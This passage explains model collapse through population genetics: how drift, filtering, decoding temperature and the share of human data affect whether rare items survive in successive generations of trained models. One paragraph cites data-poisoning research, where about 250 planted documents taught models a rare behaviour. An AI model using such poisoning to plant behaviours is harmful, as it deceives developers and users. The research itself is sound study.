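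The heterozygosity losses of $1/n$ per generation add up, so one small generation can remove as much heterozygosity as many medium-sized ones. But the chance of missing an item, about $e^{-np}$, shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. An item with ten copies rarely disappears in one generation. It usually declines over several, and it may recover along the way.

The geneticist P. R. England and colleagues tested this with fruit flies (*Drosophila*). They put some populations through a single generation with only one breeding pair, and kept others at an effective size of 100 for 57 generations. In theory, both treatments remove about 25% of heterozygosity, but an allele with a starting frequency of 5% has a 19% chance of surviving the first and roughly a 30% chance of surviving the second. As predicted, the two treatments had similar effects on heterozygosity at nine gene locations, but the single-pair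 populations kept fewer alleles.

The researchers also measured how well the flies coped with increasing concentrations of salt, and found no difference between the two treatments, even though the populations had kept different numbers of alleles. This is expected in theory, because short-term adaptation depends mainly on heterozygosity.

Effective size can also overstate the loss of alleles. Allendorf and colleagues imagine that loggers clear a forest of 500 pines except for one tree, which holds 5,000 seeds fertilised by pollen from the whole forest. Half the gene copies in the seeds come from the mother tree. Two random copies both come from her with probability 1/4, and half of those pairs descend from the same one of her two copies, so heterozygosity falls by 1/8, or 12.5%. That corresponds to an effective size of only four trees. Yet the seeds contain almost every allele in the forest,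 because their other gene copies come from hundreds of fathers. Similarly, if half the text in a corpus followed one template and the other half came from thousands of different documents, random pairs of samples would match unusually often, but few items would be missing.

This weakness affects conservation policy. In 2022 the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, adopted an indicator that counts how many populations of a species have an effective size above 500. Hoban, Forester and colleagues, who helped develop the indicator, accept the criticism from Allendorf and colleagues in *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation* (2026). A very large population could shrink by more than 90%, lose many alleles and still have an effective size above 500. They explain that the indicator shows whether a population can maintain its current heterozygosity,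 but doesn't measure how much the population has already lost. They still recommend it because governments can estimate it from simple headcounts, but they advise governments to report declines in population size alongside it.

Hoban and colleagues point out that rare alleles can also keep disappearing after the bottleneck, because a population that recovers slowly has several small generations in a row. A developer can avoid this by returning to a million samples immediately. An item that kept even one copy among 1,000 samples would then have about 1,000 copies in the next generation. Geneticists detect past bottlenecks in wild populations by comparing the number of alleles with heterozygosity, since alleles disappear sooner than heterozygosity falls.

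### The founder effect

Rare items that survive a bottleneck usually become more common. Sampling leaves an item's average frequency unchanged at $p$, and this average includes all the cases in which the item disappears and its frequency is zero. The cases in which it survives must make up the difference, so

$$E[p' \mid \text{item survives}] = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^n}.$$

In the small generation of 1,000 samples, an item with an original frequency of 1 in 10,000 survives with probability 9.5%. A surviving item has at least one copy, so its new frequency is at least 1 in 1,000. On average it is about 1 in 950, more than ten times the original. The large generations that follow preserve this higher frequency, because drift in a sample of a million is very weak.

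Geneticists call this the founder effect when a few individuals start a new population. On the South Atlantic island of Tristan da Cunha, most of the inhabitants' genes in 1961 came from 15 original ancestors. One early settler apparently carried a rare allele for retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that causes progressive blindness. Of 232 islanders tested in 1961, four had the disease, a rate of 1 in 58, compared with about 1 in 4,000 worldwide.

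The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If the only injera recipe in a small batch contains an error, a model trained on that batch alone would suggest injera more often than the original model did and repeat the error every time.

### Which training stages pass on few samples

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, rarely creates a bottleneck in the number of samples. For the Allen Institute for AI's open models, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion. Post-training, which turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant, used about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% as many, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

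The post-training sets are smaller still when counted in examples. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 examples for the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. The next stage uses 259,922 preference pairs, which train the model to favour one answer over another. For the earlier OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 939,000 fine-tuning examples, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 samples for a final stage of reinforcement learning.

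Some of the smallest training sets are found in distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher model's output. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 2,301 records of a larger model researching questions with online video. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), the student learned statistical testing from 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The set in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) was larger, with one teacher answer to each of 200,000 mathematics problems.

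If each set were a random draw, the chance of it missing an item entirely would be as follows.

| Set | Samples | Item with frequency 1 in 1,000 | Item with frequency 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video research, teacher records | 2,301 | 10% | 98% |
| Statistical testing, teacher analyses | 3,851 | 2% | 96% |
| Mathematics, teacher answers | 200,000 | practically zero | 14% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference pairs | 259,922 | practically zero | 7% |
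| Olmo 3 Instruct, fine-tuning examples | 2,152,112 | practically zero | practically zero |

These percentages describe what is missing from the set, and the trained model can lose less than that. The students in these projects had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and fine-tuning doesn't erase everything that the new data leaves out. A small set is a complete bottleneck only for information the model can't get any other way, such as a skill that only the teacher has, a behaviour that developers teach only in post-training, or everything a model knows if it trains from scratch on synthetic text. The harmonic-mean formula doesn't apply to the three OLMo 2 set sizes, because those stages train a single model, which carries its weights from one stage to the next, so they are not generations.

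Large datasets can contain very small categories. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data in which one category has more than 300,000 examples and another, labelled "Hardcoded", has 69. If a developer fine-tuned on a random 10,000 of the 2.15 million examples, the sample would have a 73% chance of missing all 69. With a random 100,000, the chance would be about 4%.

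### When filtering makes the bottleneck

Filters also reduce the number of samples, but the samples they keep are not a random draw. For web text, Ettinger and colleagues sorted documents by topic and ranked them by a quality score within each topic. In an example they give, the filter drops the lowest-ranked 40% of documents and includes each of the top 5% seven times. Ranking within topics stops the filter from removing a whole topic. The filter can still remove an item that occurs mainly in low-ranked documents, and repeating a document adds no distinct items.

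The same team chose topic proportions to minimise the average prediction error over a set of tasks. In a test, small models trained on the new mixture did better on average than with the natural proportions, but slightly worse on 13 of the 54 tasks. The team also kept only English documents in its collection of scientific PDFs, which removed all other languages from that collection, regardless of how many documents each had.

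A routine formatting check may remove most of a category of training examples. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* discarded all 207,771 fine-tuning examples that had a missing message or a turn without content. The original set included 227,579 examples of tool use, and a turn in which a model calls a tool often contains no ordinary text. The similar numbers suggest but don't prove that the check removed mostly tool-use examples.

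Filters for correctness carry a different risk. *Fisher-R1* started with 4,611 analyses and kept only those that reached the known correct conclusion and passed other checks. This almost certainly made the data more accurate. But if the teacher always failed on a rare type of problem, that type would be missing from the final set no matter how many examples there were at the start. Riis adds that failed attempts can be useful for learning tasks such as debugging, so even a filter that works as intended can discard useful data.

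*JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a more drastic version. The developers had a stronger "expert" model attempt each of about 100,000 instruction examples several times. They removed the examples it failed to answer correctly, treating them as noise or labelling errors. Some probably were errors, but others may have been valid questions about subjects the expert had rarely seen in training. Having many examples of such a subject would not protect it, because even a thousand questions about injera would all be removed if the expert got every one wrong.

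## Where trained models depart from pure drift

The formulas for pure drift assume that each training set is a random sample of the previous model's output, and that the new model copies the sample's frequencies exactly. Developers break the first assumption when they filter the data or adjust how a model generates it. Neural networks break the second because they generalise from their training data. Either departure can raise or lower an item's expected frequency, whereas drift alone leaves it unchanged.

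### Smoothing and sharpening

A learner smooths if it gives some probability to items that its training sample lacks. The simplest version mixes the observed frequency $\hat p_i$ with a fixed background distribution $\pi$:

$$p'_i = (1-u)\,\hat p_i + u\,\pi_i .$$

Geneticists use the same formula for mutation, where $u$ is the probability that a gene copy mutates and $\pi_i$ is the probability that a mutated copy becomes allele $i$. An item with no copies in the sample still gets probability $u\pi_i$, so it can come back. Suppose a batch of 1,000 bread recipes has none for injera, $u$ is 1%, and the background distribution gives injera a probability of 1 in 1,000. The next model will write an injera recipe about once in 100,000 attempts.

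A learner sharpens if it gives extra weight to common items. With a parameter $T$ below 1,

$$p'_i = \frac{\hat p_i^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,1/T}} .$$

If 900 recipes are for wheat bread and 100 for rye, a learner sampling at temperature $T = 0.8$ produces rye 6% of the time instead of 10%. An item with no copies stays at zero.

Gilestro ran several kinds of network through the same generational loop and compared them with a learner that copies exactly. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, and a feedforward network both smoothed. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious variants. An image autoencoder, which compresses pictures and reconstructs them, sharpened and collapsed faster. It started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen generations without real data it drew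 only one kind.

Adding a single parameter to the exact copier reproduced each departure, with a mutation rate producing the smoothing and a temperature producing the sharpening. The drift model is therefore easy to correct once that parameter is measured, but these small networks cannot show whether a large language model smooths or sharpens.

Smoothing is also crude protection, because the background distribution may give injera the same probability as a bread that has never existed. Riis describes a related effect in simple word-prediction models. When such a model reaches a word sequence missing from its corpus, it "backs off" by ignoring the earliest word and predicting from the shorter sequence. A vanished phrase can return this way, but the shorter sequence allows many more continuations, so distinctive prose gradually becomes generic.

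### A learner with a prior

In Bayesian terms, the background distribution comes from the learner's prior expectations, or prior for short. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, considered a learner who hears an object named $N$ times, $x$ of them with the first of two competing words. The prior is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha/2$. If $\alpha$ is small, the learner expects one word to dominate, and if it is large, the learner expects both to be about equally common. A learner who settles on a single estimate gives the first word the probability

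$$\frac{x + \alpha/2}{N + \alpha} .$$

This is the smoothing formula with $u = \alpha/(N+\alpha)$ and a background probability of one half. A chain of such learners therefore follows the Wright-Fisher process with mutation. If $\alpha$ is below about 1, the chain spends most of its time with one word dominant and the other rare.

Learners can also pick a language at random, in proportion to how probable it is given the data. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that a chain of these learners converges to the prior. Suppose the first learner's language is a random draw from the prior. That learner produces some sentences, and the next learner draws a language from the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns given those sentences. Averaged over all the sentences the first learner might have produced, the second learner's language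 is also a draw from the prior. Because each step preserves the prior, a chain that can move between all the languages approaches it from any starting point. The amount of data passed on doesn't affect this end state, though it does when learners always choose the most probable language.

Griffiths and Kalish also analyze a case with two languages, where the long-run result depends only on how often learners mistake each language for the other. If learners mistake the first language for the second 10% of the time, and the second for the first 1% of the time, a long chain of learners ends up using the first language only 9% of the time, even if it started with that language.

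An item that the prior disfavours therefore declines systematically. Under the smoothing formula, its expected frequency after $t$ generations is

$$E[p_t] = \pi + (1-u)^t (p_0 - \pi) .$$

Suppose injera makes up 2 in 1,000 of the original recipes, and a prior with a weight of 10% gives it 1 in 100,000. After ten generations the expected frequency is about 0.7 in 1,000, and after fifty it is 1 in 50,000. A larger sample would help only if it reduced the weight of the prior.

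Weak biases are easy to miss in a single generation. Reali and Griffiths ran three experiments in which people learned names for objects and passed them on. A bias towards using one name consistently did not show in the first generation's answers but was very clear a few generations later. A prior with a weight of 1% lowers injera's frequency by about 1% in one generation, which few tests would detect, and by more than 60% over a hundred generations.

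A neural network's counterpart to a prior is everything besides the new data that shapes what it learns, including its architecture, training algorithm and any earlier training. Networks do not perform exact Bayesian inference, so convergence to the prior is only a guide to their behaviour. It does suggest a risk when every generation starts from the same pretrained model. If that model has learned a lot about wheat bread and little about injera, it may repeatedly bias later generations towards wheat.

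### How decoding and filters select

Selection also has a simple formula. If an output of type $i$ reaches the next training set with probability $w_i$, its expected frequency becomes

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j} .$$

Suppose a quality filter passes 90% of wheat recipes and 80% of injera recipes, perhaps because its developers trained it mainly on wheat. Injera's frequency then falls by 11% per generation, from 2 in 1,000 to about 0.6 in 1,000 after ten generations.

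Whether the filter matters more than drift depends on how many copies of an item are in the sample. Chance hides the filter's effect when there are two injera recipes, but with 2,000, the typical random change is only about 2% and the filter largely determines the outcome. Enlarging the training set therefore weakens drift but doesn't reduce the filter's effect.

Low-temperature decoding can be far more severe. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs, and values below 1 apply the sharpening formula. Suppose a model chooses only between wheat bread and injera, learns frequencies perfectly, and writes a million recipes per generation at a temperature of 0.8. Over four generations, the expected number of injera recipes falls from 2,000 to 424, 61, 5, and then less than one. Under drift alone, injera would take about 5,800 generations to reach a 50% chance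 of being lost. Real language models apply temperature to each token instead of each recipe, so the speed would differ, but common choices would still gain share from rare ones.

Preference training teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. In the standard formulation, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its starting point. If raters consistently give injera recipes slightly lower scores, each round of training makes those recipes rarer relative to the rest.

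Sharpening also counts as selection. *Drift as a Driver of Language Change* (Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts, 2022) treats any bias towards the more common form as selection, even if that form has no other advantage.

### What a filter rewards

Selection can also preserve things that unfiltered copying would lose. Riis distinguishes two kinds of rule for deciding which text models add to a public corpus. Under a descriptive rule, they publish whatever the current corpus makes likely. Under a normative rule, they publish text that meets a standard, such as a valid proof or a program that passes its tests.

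The models in this analysis use a fixed window of preceding words and can also look ahead $L$ steps, which makes a word more probable if its continuations are more likely to pass the filter. Theorem 2 concerns whether the corpus keeps patterns too long for the model's fixed window. For example, predicting the next digit in the repeating sequence 001001001 requires the previous two digits. One is not enough, because either a 0 or a 1 can follow a 0. A model that used only the previous digit would sometimes produce 0000, which never occurs in the original.

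Riis proved that under a descriptive rule, a stable corpus contains no patterns longer than the window, so looking ahead no longer makes a difference. Under a normative rule that demands longer patterns, some of them persist. Riis measures them by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is how far the corpus's distribution differs from that of text written by a model limited to the ordinary window. For a vocabulary of $s$ tokens and a lookahead of $L$, this divergence is at most $L \log_2 s$ bits, or 4.64 bits for five tokens and a lookahead of two.

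This result does not guarantee that rare items survive, because a corpus can keep its long patterns and still lose many of its words. In an experiment with the Doyle corpus, Riis favoured words that would let the model continue for several more steps without backing off. Over ten generations, the model could write for longer without backing off than with unfiltered copying, but the text became less diverse and more repetitive.

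A filter can also select for the wrong thing. Gilestro simulated a population of 60 agents over 80 generations and scored them only on how well they agreed with one another. The agents converged on a wrong consensus. Gilestro acknowledges that the scoring rule builds in this outcome, but similar rules exist in practice. If a developer keeps only the answers that several models give, a correct answer that only one model gives will be discarded.

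### How guidance strength shifts images

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* provides experimental evidence of selection in image generators. In each generation, the researchers fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, on the previous generation's images, then generated one new image for each prompt. They repeated this for four collections: Pokémon characters, hand-drawn illustrations, butterflies and celebrities' faces.

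Of the dozen factors they examined, the guidance scale, which controls how strongly an image follows its prompt, had the largest effect. At 7.5, a common choice, the images developed exaggerated details, repetitive patterns and saturated colours. At 1.0 they became more and more blurred. An intermediate setting slowed both kinds of damage, but the best value was 2.5 for the drawings and 1.5 for the photographs. In all four collections, high settings led to exaggeration and low settings to blurring, which would be unlikely if chance had caused the damage.

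To explain this, the researchers used the genetics of quantitative traits. They compared the guidance scale to a breeder who lets only some of the animals reproduce. Part of the variation in a trait is heritable, with variance $\sigma_G^2$, and the rest is not, with variance $\sigma_E^2$. If selection moves the average of the chosen animals by $c_1$ standard deviations, the next generation's average moves by only the heritable fraction of that distance. If the chosen animals keep a fraction $c_2$ of the total variance, that becomes the next generation's heritable variance, and $\sigma_E^2$ is added afresh. After several generations, the total variance settles at

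$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{1-c_2},$$

and the average keeps moving in the same direction by

$$\frac{c_1 c_2}{\sqrt{1-c_2}}\,\sigma_E$$

per generation. If only the top 5% reproduce, $c_1$ is about 2.06 and $c_2$ about 0.14, so the average rises by roughly $0.31\,\sigma_E$ each time. Pure drift has the opposite signature: the variance shrinks towards zero and the expected average stays where it was.

The researchers applied the model to the amount of fine detail in the images. A guidance scale of 7.5 corresponded to selecting the top 5%, 2.5 to selecting half with a slight preference for more detail, and 1.0 to selecting the bottom 30%. The predicted averages matched the measured ones well over six generations. However, the researchers chose this trait because it showed a clear trend, and the theory does not determine the percentages in advance. The match shows that selection can describe the change,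 but it is weak evidence that the model would predict how other features evolve.

Even when 90% of the training images in every generation were real, the distance between the generated images and the originals doubled within six generations.

### Selection by isolated institutions

A filter can do harm even if it works as intended. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied organisations that cannot pool their data, such as hospitals under strict privacy rules. Each hospital generates synthetic records and keeps those that most closely match its own patients' records. Accurate records of a disease that is common elsewhere but absent locally look like errors, so the hospital discards them.

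The researchers analysed a lineage that keeps all its old data, including the original, and fits a bell curve to the whole collection in each generation. Without selection, accumulating data in this way almost stops the loss. The expected variance settles at a fraction

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

of its original value, which is 99.2% for 200 samples per generation. With selection towards a fixed local target, the average converges to the target and the variance falls to zero. The original data never leaves the collection, but after $t$ generations it makes up only one part in $t+1$, and everything added since then lies close to the target.

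The proof assumes bell-shaped data and a target that never changes, so the collapse to zero is an idealisation. After a rapid initial drop, the variance falls slowly, as a power of the number of generations. Qiao and colleagues propose a shared reference that several institutions build without exchanging raw records, and it reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments.

Language filters can work in the same way. A filter that judges quality by similarity to edited standard English will tend to reject text in other dialects, however common they are. The Olmo 3 developers kept only English scientific PDFs, an extreme case in which $w_i$ is zero for every other language.

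### Repeating a lineage to separate the forces

The most direct way to separate drift from selection is to run a lineage several times from the same starting model with different random seeds. Suppose each of 1,000 items appears once per sample on average. Under drift, each lineage loses about 370 of them in the first generation, but any two lineages share only about 135 of these losses. A filter that blocks 370 particular items would remove the same ones in every lineage. This comparison works only for items that start with similar frequencies, because drift also removes the rarest items first in every lineage.

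An item's average frequency across the lineages can also help reveal a departure from drift. Under drift, this average stays close to its starting value, as long as it includes the lineages that have lost the item. The recipe filter described above would lower injera's average frequency by about 69% in ten generations. Ten lineages would show this clearly if the samples originally contained 100 injera recipes, but if they contained only two, it would take about 40 lineages for the decline to exceed two standard errors.

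| Force | Expected frequency of a rare item | Losses in repeated lineages | Effect of larger samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Unchanged | Mostly different, among equally rare items | Slows the loss |
| Smoothing towards a prior | Moves towards the prior | Often temporary, since items can return | Slows the change if the prior then has less weight |
| Sharpening or low temperature | Falls | Mostly the same | Little |
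| Filter that disfavours the item | Falls | Mostly the same | Little |

A systematic decline could come from a filter or from the learner's own bias. A developer can find out which by rerunning the lineages without the filter.

Ventura and colleagues used a similar design, recruiting 400 people to learn an invented language with two nouns and two plural endings. During training, one noun appeared in the plural six times and the other eighteen times. The two endings were equally common for some participants, while for others one was five times as common as the other. Participants were more likely to use only one ending for the rarer noun, and drift alone could explain the difference.

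### Tests that use a single history

Historians of language cannot rerun the past, so they need tests that work on a single sequence of frequencies. The best-known one, the Frequency Increment Test, comes from population genetics. If $v_i$ is the frequency of a word form at time $t_i$, the test calculates

$$Y_i = \frac{v_i - v_{i-1}}{\sqrt{2\,v_{i-1}(1-v_{i-1})(t_i - t_{i-1})}}$$

for each step. The denominator adjusts for the fact that drift causes larger changes over longer intervals and at frequencies near one half. Under drift, the values of $Y_i$ should scatter around zero. If their average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the test rejects drift.

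*Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016), a preliminary version of a 2017 *Nature* paper, applied the test to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. It rejected drift for six. Four of these were becoming irregular, as when "snuck" replaced "sneaked", although linguists had generally expected verbs to become regular. The paper also showed that when the data are grouped into long periods, drift can produce the S-shaped curve that many linguists had taken as a sign of selection.

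Later work supported the overall picture but cast doubt on the results for individual verbs. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 different ways of dividing the texts into periods. Most divisions showed three to seven verbs under selection, but not always the same ones. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed selection under most divisions. The test also assumes that the values of $Y_i$ follow a bell curve, and only 63% of the analyses met that condition.

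*Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that does not need the bell curve and allows for the chance that a form disappears. The test compares how well drift alone and drift plus selection explain the data, then checks the difference against 1,000 simulated histories with drift alone. In this analysis, the ten verbs most likely to be under selection include "burn" and "spill", which Ahern and colleagues had cited as changes that drift could explain. The test also dated Spanish spelling reforms with good accuracy, which is reassuring because the cause of those changes is known.

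These three studies all used historical texts. A lineage of models would avoid some of their difficulties, because its generations are distinct and the developer knows the sample size. If the number of injera recipes in a million falls from 2,000 to 1,778 in one generation, the drop is almost five times the typical random change of 45, so drift is a very unlikely explanation. Other difficulties would remain. Karjus and colleagues point out that the Frequency Increment Test has little power when selection is very strong, because the change finishes before enough measurements exist. Low-temperature decoding that removes an item in four generations could therefore escape detection.

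### How far "drift" describes the loss of minority data

Drift describes the chance loss of items with very few copies, such as a dialect word that occurs twice in a training set, but it is a poor explanation for a visible decline in a whole language or a large category of text. A language with a million documents in each sample would typically gain or lose only 0.1% of them per generation by chance. If its share falls by 10% from one model to the next, the cause is almost certainly a filter, a decoding setting or a bias in the learner.

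Selection and drift can also act in sequence. Suppose a filter removes 99% of a language's documents, reducing the number that contain a local fact from 200 to two. Selection has caused most of the loss, but drift now has a 14% chance of removing the fact in the next generation. Attributing the whole loss to drift would suggest drawing a larger sample, but with the same filter in place, the sample would have to be a hundred times larger just to restore the original 200 copies.

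## How much real data keeps rare items alive

Drift alone eventually reduces a lineage to a single item, and larger samples only delay this. Adding human data in every generation changes the outcome because it can bring lost items back. Immigration has the same effect in genetics, where an island population keeps more of its variety if animals from a large mainland population regularly join it. For a lineage of models, the real-data budget is the number of original human samples that each generation receives.

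### Real data as immigration

Suppose a developer draws $n$ samples from the current model, adds $m$ fresh samples of human data, and uses the frequencies in the combined set as the next model's probabilities. Two random outputs of the next model correspond to two picks from the $n+m$ samples. With probability $n(n-1)/(n+m)^2$, the picks are two different samples from the old model, which differ with probability $H$, the old model's heterozygosity. If the picks are different samples and at least one is human, they differ on average with probability $H^*$, the heterozygosity of the human data. This is because an item's expected frequency in the lineage stays equal to its frequency in the human data. The next model's expected heterozygosity is therefore

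$$E[H'] = \frac{n(n-1)\,H + m(2n+m-1)\,H^*}{(n+m)^2}.$$

Heterozygosity settles where $E[H'] = H$, which gives the formula that Gilestro reports:

$$H_{\text{eq}} = H^* \,\frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2} \;\approx\; H^*\,\frac{2m}{2m+1} \quad \text{when } m \ll n .$$

The approximation does not depend on $n$. One human sample per generation keeps two thirds of the human data's heterozygosity, and ten keep 95%, whether the old model contributes 200 samples or two million. More samples from the old model dilute the human data, but they also weaken drift by the same factor.

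The size of the inherited sample does affect how long the lineage takes to settle, which is roughly $n/(2m+1)$ generations for $n$ inherited samples and $m$ human ones. With a million inherited samples and ten human ones, that is about 48,000 generations. Any real lineage of that size would stop long before then, so it would still have more heterozygosity than the equilibrium formula predicts.

Conservation biologists have a rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep an isolated population from losing too much variety. Like Gilestro's result, the rule is stated as a number of migrants, not a percentage. Each migrant carries two gene copies, so one migrant corresponds to $m = 2$, which keeps 80% of the mainland's heterozygosity. If one mainland mouse joins the ten island mice each generation, the exact formula gives 79%.

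The formula has no threshold at which a lineage becomes safe. In Gilestro's simulation, with 1,000 items and 200 inherited samples, about 5% real data, or ten human samples, kept 95% of the heterozygosity. The 5% figure depends on the 95% target and the small training set. With two million inherited samples, the same ten human samples would be 0.0005% of the data.

### The budget for one rare item

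Ten samples can preserve heterozygosity because it depends mostly on common items. They do very little for a rare one. An item with frequency $p$ appears in a batch of $m$ human samples with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m \approx 1 - e^{-mp}.$$

| Human samples per generation | Heterozygosity kept in the long run | Chance that a batch includes a 1-in-1,000 item | Chance that a batch includes a 1-in-10,000 item |
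|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | practically certain | 63% |

Gilestro concludes that developers should base the budget for human data on the rarest item they refuse to lose, and that an item with frequency $p$ needs at least $1/p$ human samples per generation. It may need more because a single copy can disappear when the developer samples from the next model.

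For a learner that copies frequencies exactly, though, a budget of $1/p$ human samples keeps the item in more than 63% of training sets, because copies from earlier batches can survive among the inherited samples. With 10,000 human and 100,000 inherited samples per generation, a 1-in-10,000 item appears in about 98% of training sets, according to the line-of-descent calculation for pure drift. With only ten human samples per generation, that share eventually falls to about 2%.

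Neural networks may need more than one copy of a rare fact to learn it. Gilestro cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to teach a model a rare behaviour. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest. This supports the idea that the number of copies matters more than their share of the data. But if a rare fact also needed 250 copies, a 1-in-10,000 fact would require 2.5 million human samples per generation instead of 10,000. That figure is only a rough guide, because a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to learn than an ordinary fact.

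Pretraining usually meets even the larger requirement. In the first phase of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, about 8 trillion tokens were not deliberately synthetic, so an item that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 8,000 times. Post-training is more likely to lose rare items. Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data for this stage was synthetic. If 2% of a set of 200,000 examples came from people, those 4,000 examples would have a 98% chance of including an item that occurs once per 1,000 examples, but only a 4% chance of including one that occurs once per 100,000.

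### Choosing which human data to add

A developer can also choose the human data instead of drawing it at random. Injera recipes make up 2 in 1,000 of the original human bread recipes, so a random sample of ten has only a 2% chance of including one. Adding one on purpose guarantees that injera is in the training set.

Gilestro simulated this choice by dividing 1,000 items into ten topics. When the whole real-data budget went to one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived. When the same budget was spread evenly over all ten, 7% did. Concentrating the budget may not have saved more items in total. If the topics had equally many rare items, half of one topic's rare items would be 5% of all of them, slightly less than the 7% saved by spreading the budget. Targeting mainly determines which items survive, and the developer must know in advance which ones are at risk.

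### When the share matters as well

The rule that only the count matters assumes that the learner copies frequencies without bias. Gilestro's image network sharpened and lost all but one of its thirty kinds of digit without real data, but it kept all thirty when about 10% of the digits in each generation were real.

Gilestro attributes the difference between this 10% and the 5% in the exact simulation to the network's sharpening. That is plausible, but the two figures also measure different things. The 5% preserved most of the heterozygosity among 1,000 items, while the 10% preserved all thirty kinds. None of the thirty was as rare as the facts and words in the tail of a large text corpus, so we can't infer from the experiment what percentage a language model would need. In a recurrent network, the match with the original distribution kept improving as the share of real data rose to 40%,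 the highest tested.

Selection makes the share important. Suppose a filter multiplies a rare item's frequency by $w$ in each generation, and human data that bypasses the filter makes up a fraction $g$ of the training set. The item's expected frequency then settles at

$$p_{\text{eq}} = \frac{g\,p^*}{1-(1-g)\,w},$$

where $p^*$ is its frequency in the human data. The filter that passes 90% of wheat recipes and 80% of injera recipes has $w = 0.89$. With 10% human data, injera settles at half its original frequency, or 1 in 1,000. With 1% human data, it settles at about 1 in 6,000. Making the training set a hundred times larger would leave these expected frequencies unchanged, even though it would contain a hundred times as many human recipes. A developer therefore needs enough human samples to counter drift and a large enough share of them to counter selection.

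### Replacing old data or keeping it

Many early experiments on model collapse discarded all earlier data at each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to everything collected so far. The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, the error on test stories rose over the generations. When they accumulated it, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training sets do not fully explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with purely synthetic text equal in size to the accumulated set.

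GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment at a kindergarten reading level. The stories contained few of the rare items found in human writing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether accumulation would preserve those items.

A simple linear model explains why accumulation limits the error. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the pool, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to $1/i^2$. The sum

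$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

is finite, so the error never exceeds a fixed limit. Dey and Donoho's *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider class of statistical models.

The same sum limits drift. If a learner copies frequencies exactly and the pool contains $k$ batches after the latest addition, that generation reduces heterozygosity by a fraction $1/(nk^2)$ instead of $1/n$. Over any number of generations, the total loss is at most about $0.64/n$, less than one generation of replacement would cause. Rare items can't disappear from the pool, because accumulation always keeps the original copies. But an item that starts with a single copy still has a 5% chance of being absent from all of the first ten synthetic batches, which would leave one copy in a pool eleven times its original size.

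Trained networks can lose rare details even when the data still contains them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained successive image models on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of faces. When each model's images replaced the earlier training data, the models eventually produced a single type of face. When the images were added to the earlier data instead, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. This comes from inspecting sample images rather than counting features, but it is direct evidence that accumulating data can prevent collapse to a single type of face and still lose rarer features.

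Training on an ever-growing pool also takes more and more compute. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested a compromise in which the pool grows but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of it. In five settings, from simple bell curves to language-model pretraining, the error on real data was between those for replacement and full accumulation, and it usually levelled off.

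With this procedure, the amount of human data in each training sample shrinks over time unless people add more to the pool. If one batch in ten is human, a training sample of a million contains about 100,000 human samples. If one batch in a hundred is human, the training sample contains about 10,000, including about one original copy of a 1-in-10,000 item. But an item missing from one model's sample can return in a later one because it remains in the pool. Seddik and colleagues simulated a similar procedure with only ten samples per generation, and only one of 100 lineages was ever reduced to a single item in 500 generations.

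### Stored data and fresh data

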